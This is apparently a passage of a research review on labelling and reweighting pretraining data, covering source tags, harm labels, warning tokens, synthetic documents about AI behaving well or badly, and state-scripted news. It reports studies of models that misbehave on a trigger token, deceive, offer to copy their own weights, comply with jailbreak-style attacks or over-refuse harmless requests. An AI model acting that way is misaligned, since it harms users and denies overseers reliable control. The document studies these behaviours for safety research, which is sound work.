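The educational score is the closest thing in this experiment to a reliability label. It comes from a simple statistical model trained on 410,000 web pages that Llama 3 70B had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. The three-level version made no difference when it came first, which is discouraging for simple labels such as "reliable" and "unreliable". But the corpus already excluded every page that scored below 3, and those are the pages where a warning would be most useful. The benefit of such a label should also appear when sources disagree, and general knowledge tests would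 miss much of it.

The gains from different tags don't simply add together when the tags are combined. A model trained with both the web address and the two-digit score learned faster at first but finished about level with one trained without tags. A developer therefore can't assume that labels for track record, interest and competence would each help if a document carried all of them.

A control experiment makes the gains harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues put the same five new, meaningless tokens in front of the documents, and the model still averaged 47.1, most of the way to the 47.3 it reached with detailed scores. Its attention to the tokens differed between good and poor documents, so the researchers think it inferred quality from the text and used the tokens to store that information. If so, tags may help partly by giving the model a place to store an estimate of quality it can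 already make.

They also tested parts of the web address separately. The model paid most attention to "https://", which was useless as a tag on its own (46.6). The domain name alone gave 47.2, and the rest of the address gave 46.9. The rest of the address often summarises the page, and the model can copy words from it, which lowers the loss without teaching the model much.

When the tag comes after the document, the model has to predict it. In this position, the gains were generally smaller, and the two-digit score did worse than the three-level one. The model predicted the exact score very accurately, perhaps at the expense of learning other things.

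Placing an identifier after the text might also help a model retain the source of what it learns, which the models in the implicit meta-learning experiments seemed to lose. *Cite Pretrain*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, tested this with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that had to cite documents from their own training. Adding only an identifier to the end of each document worked poorly. Citations were up to 30.2% more precise when the researchers also restated each fact in many forms and trained the model in both directions, from source to fact and from fact to source.

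Developers of large models have started to use tags anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose pretraining documents begin with a tag giving their content type, language, domain and source. The paper cites the earlier research on efficiency as the reason. Unlike Gao and colleagues, the model's developers include the tag in the loss at first and leave it out only later, once they expect the model to have learned to use it.

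### Answers that differ by country

Sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. The answer to "Which agency releases census numbers?" differs between Sri Lanka and India, and a model trained on both countries' newspapers has to give the answer that applies. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news articles that each began with their web address, country and continent.

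They tested the models on 1,700 questions like the one about the census, asking each one about two countries with different correct answers. A model passed if its preference moved towards the right answer in both cases. All the prompts named the country, so the comparison isolates the effect of training with tags.

| Model size | Trained without tags | Trained with tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
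| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with tags helped, but using a larger model helped much more. The larger model passed 21.4% of the time even when trained without tags, because the prompt specified which country the question was about. Each model was trained only once, so the increase in the benefit of tags from 1.7 to 2.8 points may be due to chance.

The web address alone did nearly as well as all three fields together at predicting new articles. About 43% of addresses contain a country code such as ".uk", and a newspaper's name often indicates its country. When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, the model became worse at predicting articles from there, whatever tags they used. As with MeCo, training with tags also had a drawback, since in a check with a different architecture, the model trained with tags predicted untagged articles somewhat worse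 than one trained without them (perplexity 10.5 against 10.0).

Mukherjee and colleagues also report gains of 8.4 and 5.1 points at 3 billion parameters on two tests of opinions and social norms in different countries. These tests measure how well a model predicts the answers that fit a given country. A model could become very good at that without any change in the values it expresses by default.

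Tagging suits this problem better than it suits unreliable sources. The right agency depends on the country, so the model should change its answer with the tag. But if a forum is wrong about the boiling point of water, a user has no reason to want the forum's answer.

### Describing the source, content and stability

Li and colleagues replaced the web address with a description closer to a historian's notes. Their method, KoCo, gives each document one of ten source types (such as academic, government or personal), one of eleven content types (such as reference, news or opinion), and one of four degrees of stability, from "ephemeral" for stock prices to "evergreen" for mathematics. A small language model writes the tags after reading the page and its address, and stronger models agree with about four in five of its tags.

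The researchers trained the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens. Training on ordinary text lowered its average score on ten tests from 52.42 to 51.64, while training on the same text with KoCo tags raised it from 52.42 to 53.48, even though the test prompts contained no tags.

The larger improvement on TruthfulQA, with a tag in the prompt, came from the best of five tags that they compared.

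| Source in the prompt | Stability | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (x.com) | Ephemeral | Opinion | 34.75 |
| Community (4chan.org) | Ephemeral | Opinion | 35.07 |
| Community (reddit.com) | Ephemeral | Discussion | 35.35 |
| No tag | | | 36.61 |
| Academic (official docs) | Long-term | Instructional | 37.89 |
| Publication (official FAQ) | Long-term | Instructional | 40.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model has learned how the type of source relates to factual reliability. The order of the scores fits this conclusion, but all three fields differ between the top and bottom of the table. Instructional text may avoid popular misconceptions more often than opinion does, whoever publishes it.

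The last two rows are more useful because they differ only in the source. The FAQ scored 2.5 points higher than the academic source, although nobody would expect an FAQ to be more reliable. A more likely reason is that an FAQ consists of questions and answers, like the test. The two rows labelled "opinion" and "ephemeral" also differ only in the source, and their scores are 0.3 points apart. A convincing test would keep the content and stability fixed and compare sources that use the same format but differ in accuracy.

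The source field also did little for the model's default behaviour. Without a tag in the prompt, the model averaged 53.48 when trained with all three fields and 53.43 when the researchers removed the source. Removing the content type gave 53.46, and removing stability gave 53.32. Any two fields therefore produced nearly the whole gain, much as scrambled addresses did. On TruthfulQA, removing the source lowered the untagged score by 0.3 points, while removing stability raised it by 1.3. However, the starting model had already seen the address of nearly every document in its pretraining, which could have made a source field redundant.

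Models trained from scratch avoid that problem, but their results on TruthfulQA point in both directions.

| Model trained from scratch | Ordinary | KoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion parameters, 8 billion tokens | 43.4 | 48.3 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 8 billion tokens | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 0.3 billion parameters, 24 billion tokens | 41.6 | 39.5 |

Truthfulness scores for such small models are hard to interpret. The scores all started near 50 and tended to fall during training, probably because a model has to learn a popular misconception before it can repeat it. A higher score can therefore mean that a model has learned less. KoCo raised the average over all ten tests in each of the three comparisons, from 38.2 to 40.8 in the longest run, so there is stronger evidence that it helps general learning than that it improves truthfulness.

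Li and colleagues trained models with at most 1.6 billion parameters. Implicit meta-learning first became noticeable at about 1 billion, so larger models might make more use of the source field.

### What the tags leave out

Most of these tags give a document's origin or genre. Readers need to know both before they judge a source, but they need more information to apply the six criteria for weighing testimony.

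| Tag | What it describes | Criteria it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Publisher | Track record, competence and interest, if the model learns these from other text |
| Full web address | Publisher and subject of the page | The same, separately for each subject |
| Educational score | How well the page teaches | Competence, weakly |
| Topic and format | Subject and genre | None directly |
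| Country | Place of publication | Closeness to the event, for local news |
| KoCo description | Kind of publisher, genre and expected lifetime | Competence and interest, weakly |

A domain name, like a witness's name, lets someone look up a record but doesn't contain one. The scrambled addresses show that the gains so far don't depend on looking up that record. A full address could in principle help a model apply Fricker's point that competence varies with the topic, because the model could learn that a site is reliable on cricket and unreliable on medicine. The KoCo categories are too broad for that, and they can also hide a conflict of interest. A drug trial that the manufacturer paid for would still count as "academic" if it appeared in a journal.

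Fit with other evidence can't come from a tag, since it depends on everything else the model has read.

No tag in these experiments shows whether a document is independent of the others, and domain names can make dependence harder to see. When fifty newspapers print the same agency report with small changes, the copies carry fifty different domain names and can look like separate sources, although a historian would count them as one witness.

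Developers could mark which documents derive from the same report by giving them all the same random string, without having to decide who is trustworthy. Scrambled addresses worked as well as real ones, so a meaningless string should be enough to group the documents. Training would also have to reward the model for counting each group only once, which the next-token loss doesn't do.

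## Pretraining with labels for harmful text

The experiments with web addresses mostly measured what a model knows and how fast it learns. Researchers have also labelled pretraining text to change what a model does, for example to stop it insulting people or helping with a crime. These labels mark text as undesirable rather than unreliable, which limits what the results can show about trust in sources.

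### Harmful text and unreliable text

Text can be reliable but harmful, like a correct account of how to make a virus spread more easily, or unreliable but harmless, like a fan page that gives the wrong year for a cup final. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial medical world where the same fact can count as benign or harmful depending on how it is worded. The statement that drug B leads to heart failure counts as benign, because a patient may need to know the side effect. The statement that heart failure can be caused by drug B counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. A reliability label would have to treat the two statements alike, since they express the same fact.

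Harm labels also have a different aim from reliability labels. A model should usually still believe a harmful truth but not tell it to someone who would misuse it. When a text is unreliable, the model should be able to report its claim without believing it. A harm label can therefore work completely without showing that labels can change what a model believes.

Harm labels are also easier to produce than accuracy labels, because a classifier can usually recognise an insult from the sentence alone, while checking a casualty figure requires information from outside the sentence.

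### Conditional training on preference scores

Most of this research builds on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Korbak, Shi and colleagues. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate aims: to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. Automatic tools scored the text, despite the title's reference to human preferences. The introduction lists falsehoods among the things people don't want from a model, but none of the three tasks measures them.

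The researchers scored every sentence, or every line of code, and compared five ways of using the scores with ordinary training.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes documents with a low average score | Best or second-best scores, but the largest loss of general ability on two tasks |
| Conditional training | Puts a "bad" tag before the segment, and a "good" tag before others | Best scores on two tasks, with little loss of general ability |
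| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of the segment's tokens | Large improvement on offensive text, small on the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives the segment less weight | Slight improvement |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, after subtracting the score the model expected | Slight improvement |

Conditional training is tagging at a finer scale. If $x^k$ is the $k$-th segment of a document and $c^k$ its tag, the loss is

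$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_{x} \log p(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots)$$

The training objective includes the probability of the tags, so the model learns to predict them as well as to use them. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked much better than tagging whole documents. They also left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability.

The average probability a classifier gave that the model's output was offensive fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training, nearly a thirteenfold reduction. Conditional training also held up well when another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour, although the search was still making progress when it ended.

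Weighting may have performed poorly because it was so mild. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a segment's loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the segment's score and $\beta$ is a constant. For offensive text, $R$ runs from 0 down to −1, and the researchers settled on a $\beta$ of 1. The most offensive segment therefore still counted about 37% as much as an inoffensive one.

The tenfold reductions depend on the good tag, which the researchers put at the start of even the samples they call unconditional, where the model had no other prompt. They also put it before the adversarial prompts and set the probability of the bad tag to zero. Without these measures, a model that fits its corpus perfectly would write offensive sentences about as often as the corpus contains them, like the untagged model in the forum example. The results for conditional training are therefore evidence only about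 behaviour conditioned on the good tag. The filtered models had no tag, so their lower scores do reflect a change in default behaviour.

The distinction may hardly matter to users when the company running the model adds the good tag to every prompt, but it does once other people control the prompt. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes openly released models trained with content tags. In a toy example, the tags could turn the same base model into a helpful or very unhelpful chatbot.

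### Learning first and correcting afterwards

Developers usually let a model learn from everything and correct its behaviour later. To test this approach, Korbak and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way on the first half or nine tenths of the data and used the scores only for the rest. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 when the feedback began halfway, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The corrected model did as badly after one round of adversarial search as the model trained with tags from the start did after ten.

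The comparison favors an early start in two ways. First, a model that begins with tags also sees more tagged text, so timing and quantity change together, and Korbak and colleagues attribute the benefit to the amount of feedback. Second, adding new tags to a trained model made it temporarily worse for about the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter correction run.

### A warning token inside harmful passages

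Maini and colleagues combined several methods in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They rewrote harmful pages, as in the Duluth postcard example, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those conversations into articles of moral education. Finally, they inserted copies of a warning token at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length.

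The researchers measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. After safety post-training, every model's rate was close to zero. The rates diverged after the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. This kind of training is unrelated to safety but tends to weaken what models learned in post-training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
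|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the warning token | about 8% |

Filtering out harmful pages made the model slightly easier to attack, whereas it worked well for Korbak and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A model that has read few insults will rarely produce one unprompted, but it also hasn't learned to recognise a harmful request. Tice and colleagues likewise got better results from adding documents about well-behaved AI than from filtering alone.

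The new text accounts for the fall from 38.8% to 20.0%. This fall occurs without a tag in the prompt, so the new text changed the model's default behaviour, but it consists of extra documents rather than labels. The token accounts for at most the remaining 12 points, and some of those are probably due to a special way of generating text.

This method, which Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations at each step. It calculates the probability that the next token would be the warning, discards the half of the candidates where that probability is highest, and keeps the most likely of the rest. It works because the model had to learn to predict the warning. If $h$ is the probability that a passage is harmful, given the text so far, and warnings take up 5% of the positions in harmful passages, then a well-trained model should give

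$$p(\text{warning}) \approx 0.05\,h$$

A warning probability of 0.04 would mean that the passage is about 80% likely to be harmful, so the model can act as its own harm classifier. Unlike a web address before a document, the warning token gives the model constant practice at judging what it reads. SafeBeam uses that judgement. The low attack rate therefore depends on SafeBeam looking for the tag, even though the prompt doesn't contain one.

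Maini and colleagues argue that the token has to be used from pretraining onward. When they added it only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, attack success was about 30%, nearly four times the 8% rate of the model pretrained with it. But that model was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. If standard pretraining here means unfiltered web text, adding the token late lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, while adding it early lowered the rate from 20% to about 8%. The early token still removed a larger share of the successful attacks, but the two reductions, about 9 and 12 points, differ much less than the final rates do.

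The labels were rough. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used the harm classifier that Maini and colleagues released and checked it against Claude Opus 4.6. Claude gave the highest harm rating to only about 3% of the documents that the classifier had put in that category. Classifying text by reliability would be harder than classifying it by harm. Minder and colleagues also found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models, although Maini and colleagues had not found this problem in their own test.

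### When to introduce the labels

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, repeated this training with models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tokens after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never, and used only safe text until then. They also trained versions without the warning token. They tested the models straight after pretraining, after post-training, and after fine-tuning on mathematics, using both ordinary generation and SafeBeam.

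| Stage of testing | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

The benefit of introducing labels early survived later fine-tuning, but mainly when the models generated text with SafeBeam. Under ordinary generation, a model did better if it had spent the first fifth of its training on safe text. Probes of the models' internal activity separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the token had been present from the beginning. Early labels therefore taught the models to tell the two kinds of text apart, but this did not by itself produce the safest default behaviour.

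The pattern for SafeBeam has one exception. When an algorithm optimised a string of characters to add to each harmful request, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted better than those that started at 0%.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety training can work, but they haven't tested this. An earlier start also means more rewritten pages and refusals. They point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of this data, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Quantity could still contribute, since its effect and that of timing might partly cancel. The error bars on attack success cover five sampling seeds, so they don't show how much the results would change if the same pretraining were run again.

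Starting early did not make the models less capable. They averaged 37.2% on seven tests when the start was at 0% of pretraining, compared with 36.1% when they were trained on safe text throughout. The gap was wider on trivia questions, at 12.7% against 6.0%. Sam and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the synthetic text, though some of it may come from facts lost when the harmful pages were removed.

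### Changing behaviour when the tag is absent

Two newer methods use a tag during training and then test the model without it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, continued pretraining several open models on biology papers, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to give hazardous answers to hazardous questions when the token came before the answer, and to refuse when it was absent.

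In tests without the token, the main 14-billion-parameter model answered 17.9% of hazardous biology questions correctly, down from 79.2%. Its score on ordinary knowledge questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The model's default behaviour did change, but fine-tuning on refusals alone can also change it. A model that learned only to refuse got 1.9% of the hazardous questions right, and its score on ordinary questions dropped to 47.9%. Training on hazardous answers as well as refusals made the model refuse fewer harmless questions.

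The experiment also shows how a harm label differs in purpose from a reliability label. Lee and colleagues varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. The more a model still knew about the hazardous subject, the better it confined its refusals to hazardous questions (a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). Their method works better when the model has learned the labelled material accurately, whereas a developer who labels a text as unreliable wants the model to discount it.

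In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) measured behavior more broadly. During midtraining, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave when a special token is present and behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in its instructions, and afterward removed the token.

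Without the token, the model gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no midtraining. On six other tests, including tests of deception and an offer to copy its own weights, the rates were 17% and 41%. The comparison model had seen the token's name in its instructions, spelled out in ordinary tokens, so the improvement must come from what the midtrained model learned about the token from the documents. Teaching a model what a label means before post-training can therefore limit which dispositions it later picks up.

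The method isn't dependable yet. It did not work consistently at 30 or 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the fine-tuning instructions brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. A plain instruction during fine-tuning that the model gives harmful advice worked at least as well, without any midtraining.

### Comments in the assistant's own voice

Minder and colleagues ran the study that comes closest to testing how annotated pretraining text affects values. They added short comments to about 10% of pretraining documents. By volume, half of these documents were harmful and half were harmless. Another language model wrote each comment in the first person, judging the preceding text in light of a written constitution. The same special token introduced both the comments and, later, the assistant's replies in conversation.

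The researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both then went through identical post-training. They measured the models' values with moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as whether an AI that discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug should report them.

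The model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option in dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding comments only at the end of pretraining made the model resist attacks but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas, so attack success is a poor measure of values.

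Users would get this behaviour by default, because the token is part of every conversation. Replacing the token with the plain word "assistant" barely changed the values, so they don't depend on that token alone. After further training on chemistry text, the model's lead in the dilemmas shrank in absolute terms but did not disappear.

It is less clear that labels caused the improvement. In smaller models, third-person comments, which are much closer to labels, left adherence to the constitution near the level of ordinary training. The first-person comments seem to work by giving the model a character to imitate. The improvement on the dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training replies had the same character. It was only about 2 points in a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Each condition had only one training run at the larger size, so the result needs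 repeating.

Li, Tang and colleagues went further and trained a model to label its own answers as it writes them. They inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words in the training text, and ended the text after an unsafe verdict. In their medical world, attackers who supplied the opening words of a reply succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a model trained on filtered text and 43.0% for one trained on rewritten text. This method needs no outside procedure to check for the label, but the model may still be disposed to write the harmful answer and stop only when it reads what it has written.

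### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have labelled pretraining documents by reliability and then measured the finished model's values or dispositions. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) surveys research on how models treat sources they are given. *TRACE* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to rate a text's reliability from 0.1 to 1, which teaches it to assess sources but doesn't test whether the model's own conduct changes.

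The harm studies can't fill this gap, because their labels directly mark the conduct that the researchers want to prevent, such as insults. A label that marks a newspaper as accurate contains no information about whether an AI should deceive its developers. It could affect a model's willingness to deceive them only indirectly, if the model adopted the attitudes of accurate writers along with their facts. The truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed suggests how this might happen, but they tested it only on questions of fact.

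A direct test would have to separate accuracy from attitude, since accurate publications also differ from inaccurate ones in style and politics. Researchers could build two corpora from invented publications. In one, the accurate publications would favor human oversight of AI and the inaccurate ones would oppose it. In the other, the positions would be reversed. Researchers would train models on each corpus with and without reliability labels, then test them all on prompts without labels. If the answers of the models trained with labels matched the accurate publications' position for both corpora, and those of the models trained without labels did so less often, the labels would have changed a disposition.

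## Changing how much of each source a model reads

A developer can also leave documents unlabelled and change how much of each kind the model reads. Researchers have tested how this affects a model's dispositions and opinions, though they have usually chosen the text for its content rather than its source.

### Adding examples of AI behaving well

Tice and colleagues tested whether reading about AI systems that misbehave makes a model more likely to misbehave. Web text contains plenty of this material, from films about hostile machines to research papers on models that deceive their developers. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied only the text about AI.

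The researchers trained the first model on the unfiltered text. For the second, they used a keyword list to remove documents. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", were enough by themselves to remove a document. Others, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible, so the list removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, including a news report on a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. The researchers replaced the removed text with repeats of the remaining text.

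The third and fourth models read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. For 2,671 of their two-option test scenarios, the researchers had language models write about 2,800 documents per scenario in which an AI in a similar situation chose the misaligned option, and about as many in which it chose the aligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The other 1,503 scenarios, which came from a textbook on AI safety, had no matching documents.

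The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. For the last column, the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios | Matching scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
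| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The filter removed over 46 billion tokens and the good examples came to only 5.5 billion, so the amount of text can't fully explain the difference. Much of the removed text was about software, biology or the military, while every good example was a synthetic document about an AI making the kind of choice that the model faces in the test.

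The first two rows are hard to interpret because a model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, since the researchers averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which may partly explain its 45%. If so, ordinary web text about AI does less harm than the comparison with the filtered model suggests. The benefit of the good examples is much clearer, since choosing by position can't explain a score of 9%.

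### Timing and cost

Tice and colleagues also trained models that read the synthetic documents only near the end. The first figure in each cell is from before post-training and the second from after it, with the same helpful, honest and harmless prompt.

| When the model read the synthetic documents | AI behaving well | AI behaving badly |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 9%, then 9% | 51%, then 21% |
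| Midtraining only (0.5 billion tokens) | 6%, then 14% | 67%, then 42% |
| After midtraining (0.5 billion tokens) | 1%, then 9% | 74%, then 43% |

Half a billion tokens at the end of training helped as much as eleven times that amount spread throughout it. This is convenient for developers, who can train a model they already have on such text. It also means that a source's influence doesn't depend only on its weight in the loss formula. The same document counts for more if the model reads it late, whereas a historian would have no reason to trust a chronicle more because they read it last.

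Models that read the bad examples throughout training did better after post-training than the unfiltered model (21% against 34%), while models that read them late did worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model away from bad conduct if the model has already read examples of it. That would fit the harm-label experiments in which filtering made models easier to attack. But the team trained each model only once, so the result needs to be replicated.

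The average score on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% with good examples throughout and 47% with good examples added late. Most of the larger drop came from two tests, of school science and everyday physical reasoning. The model with bad examples throughout averaged 46%, so the drop probably came from the synthetic text or the changed order of the data, and had little to do with whether the examples showed good or bad behaviour.

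When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, even the one trained on text about well-behaved AI.

### Objections to the tests

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, saying their models are too small for realistic tasks with tools. In defence of the test, they report that GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time under a helpful, harmless and honest prompt, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The fine-tuning on bad advice also raised misalignment scores, as it should if the test measures something real. But if the misaligned option is as easy to spot as the GPT-5.2 result suggests, a model can score well by knowing what a good AI is supposed to choose.

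A second objection is that the synthetic documents resemble the test. The researchers answer mainly with the held-out scenarios, where the good examples did work. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios in the same format and on overlapping subjects, so the held-out results show that the effect extends to new but similar scenarios.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to a trading route, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. One set of models read 190 million tokens of synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another set read about dispatchers who seek profit. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

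When the motives conflicted in later tests, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The charter model's knowledge and endorsement of the charter in conversation stayed about the same.

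This makes the persistence reported by Tice and colleagues less reassuring. They say that their post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests, whereas their synthetic documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, so little in post-training can have contradicted what the models had read. The results from the dispatch job suggest that a few contradictory examples might have undone the documents' effect, and that questions about a model's principles alone might not have revealed the change.

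### The missing comparison of genres

Tice and colleagues varied the AI behavior depicted in two sets of synthetic documents, but included every genre in both. They don't report whether research papers changed the models more than science fiction did, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of source type.

Their closest comparison used two collections of stories. One was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. The other followed a virtuous being whose name was a special token. Both reduced misalignment much less than the main documents did. But the stories mostly lacked high-stakes situations, much of their text was plot and scenery, and the main documents also included science fiction, so the result doesn't show that models learn less from fiction.

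A fairly simple experiment would settle this. Researchers could sort the existing documents by genre, match them by scenario and length, and train one model on each genre. If the model trained on research papers learned more than the one trained on science fiction, the models would be responding to the kind of source.

### State-scripted news

Research on political opinions comes closer to comparing sources. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that language models reflect the political biases of their training corpora and carry them into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

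The most thorough recent study is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some news articles, which newspapers print on the central government's orders. The researchers had already traced 530,694 such articles, and they added 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for wording that overlapped with these articles.

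About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. For documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, so these documents remained because they differ somewhat from one another. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a tag with the domain name would not have shown the origin of most of this text.

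Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones by topic, date and length. They trained a third version on general Chinese web pages. All three then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 political questions in Chinese.

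After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged its answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy after training on 64,000 documents, the model trained on web pages answered that it is, the one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted articles described a democratic country.

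The two sets of news articles cover the same events in the same period, so the difference between them probably comes from the scripts' content and wording. It doesn't come from trust in a source, because the model had no indication of which articles the government had written. The measure records how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues also point out that the model read all this text at the end of its pretraining, when new text has the most influence.

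For commercial models, the evidence is less direct. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. But Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do even without a script, and a comparison between languages can't separate that from the effect of scripted text. Waight and colleagues agree that none of their six studies is decisive alone. Together they make a strong case, because the scripted text is in the corpora, training on it has the predicted effect, and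 finished models show the predicted pattern.

All of this can happen without anyone targeting language models, but some governments already target them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, describes a "mainstream values corpus" that the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, the *People's Daily*, developed for training Chinese models.

### Models that read nothing after a certain year

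Some researchers have changed the mix of sources far more drastically, by leaving out everything after a cut-off date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained the same way with a cut-off of 1913.

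Such models take on some of the attitudes in their texts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that its classical Chinese model, which has a cut-off of 1840, reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives an example from models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, while the larger one invented population statistics. Given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

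These are single samples, but they illustrate the difference between conditioned and default behaviour. The phrase in the prompt indicates what kind of article the text belongs to, much as a source tag would. To find out which values the model expresses without such a cue, researchers would need to ask it many neutrally worded moral questions.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used moral questions to study people. In the study, 240 participants predicted whether a model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Half of the design used talkie and half used the modern GPT-5.5. Interacting with talkie weakened people's tendency to think that earlier generations were more moral. Yakura and colleagues warn that this doesn't show what people in 1930 believed, and that every available modern model differs from historical ones in more than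 its cut-off. Talkie is smaller than GPT-5.5 and had different post-training, so a difference in their moral judgements could have several causes.

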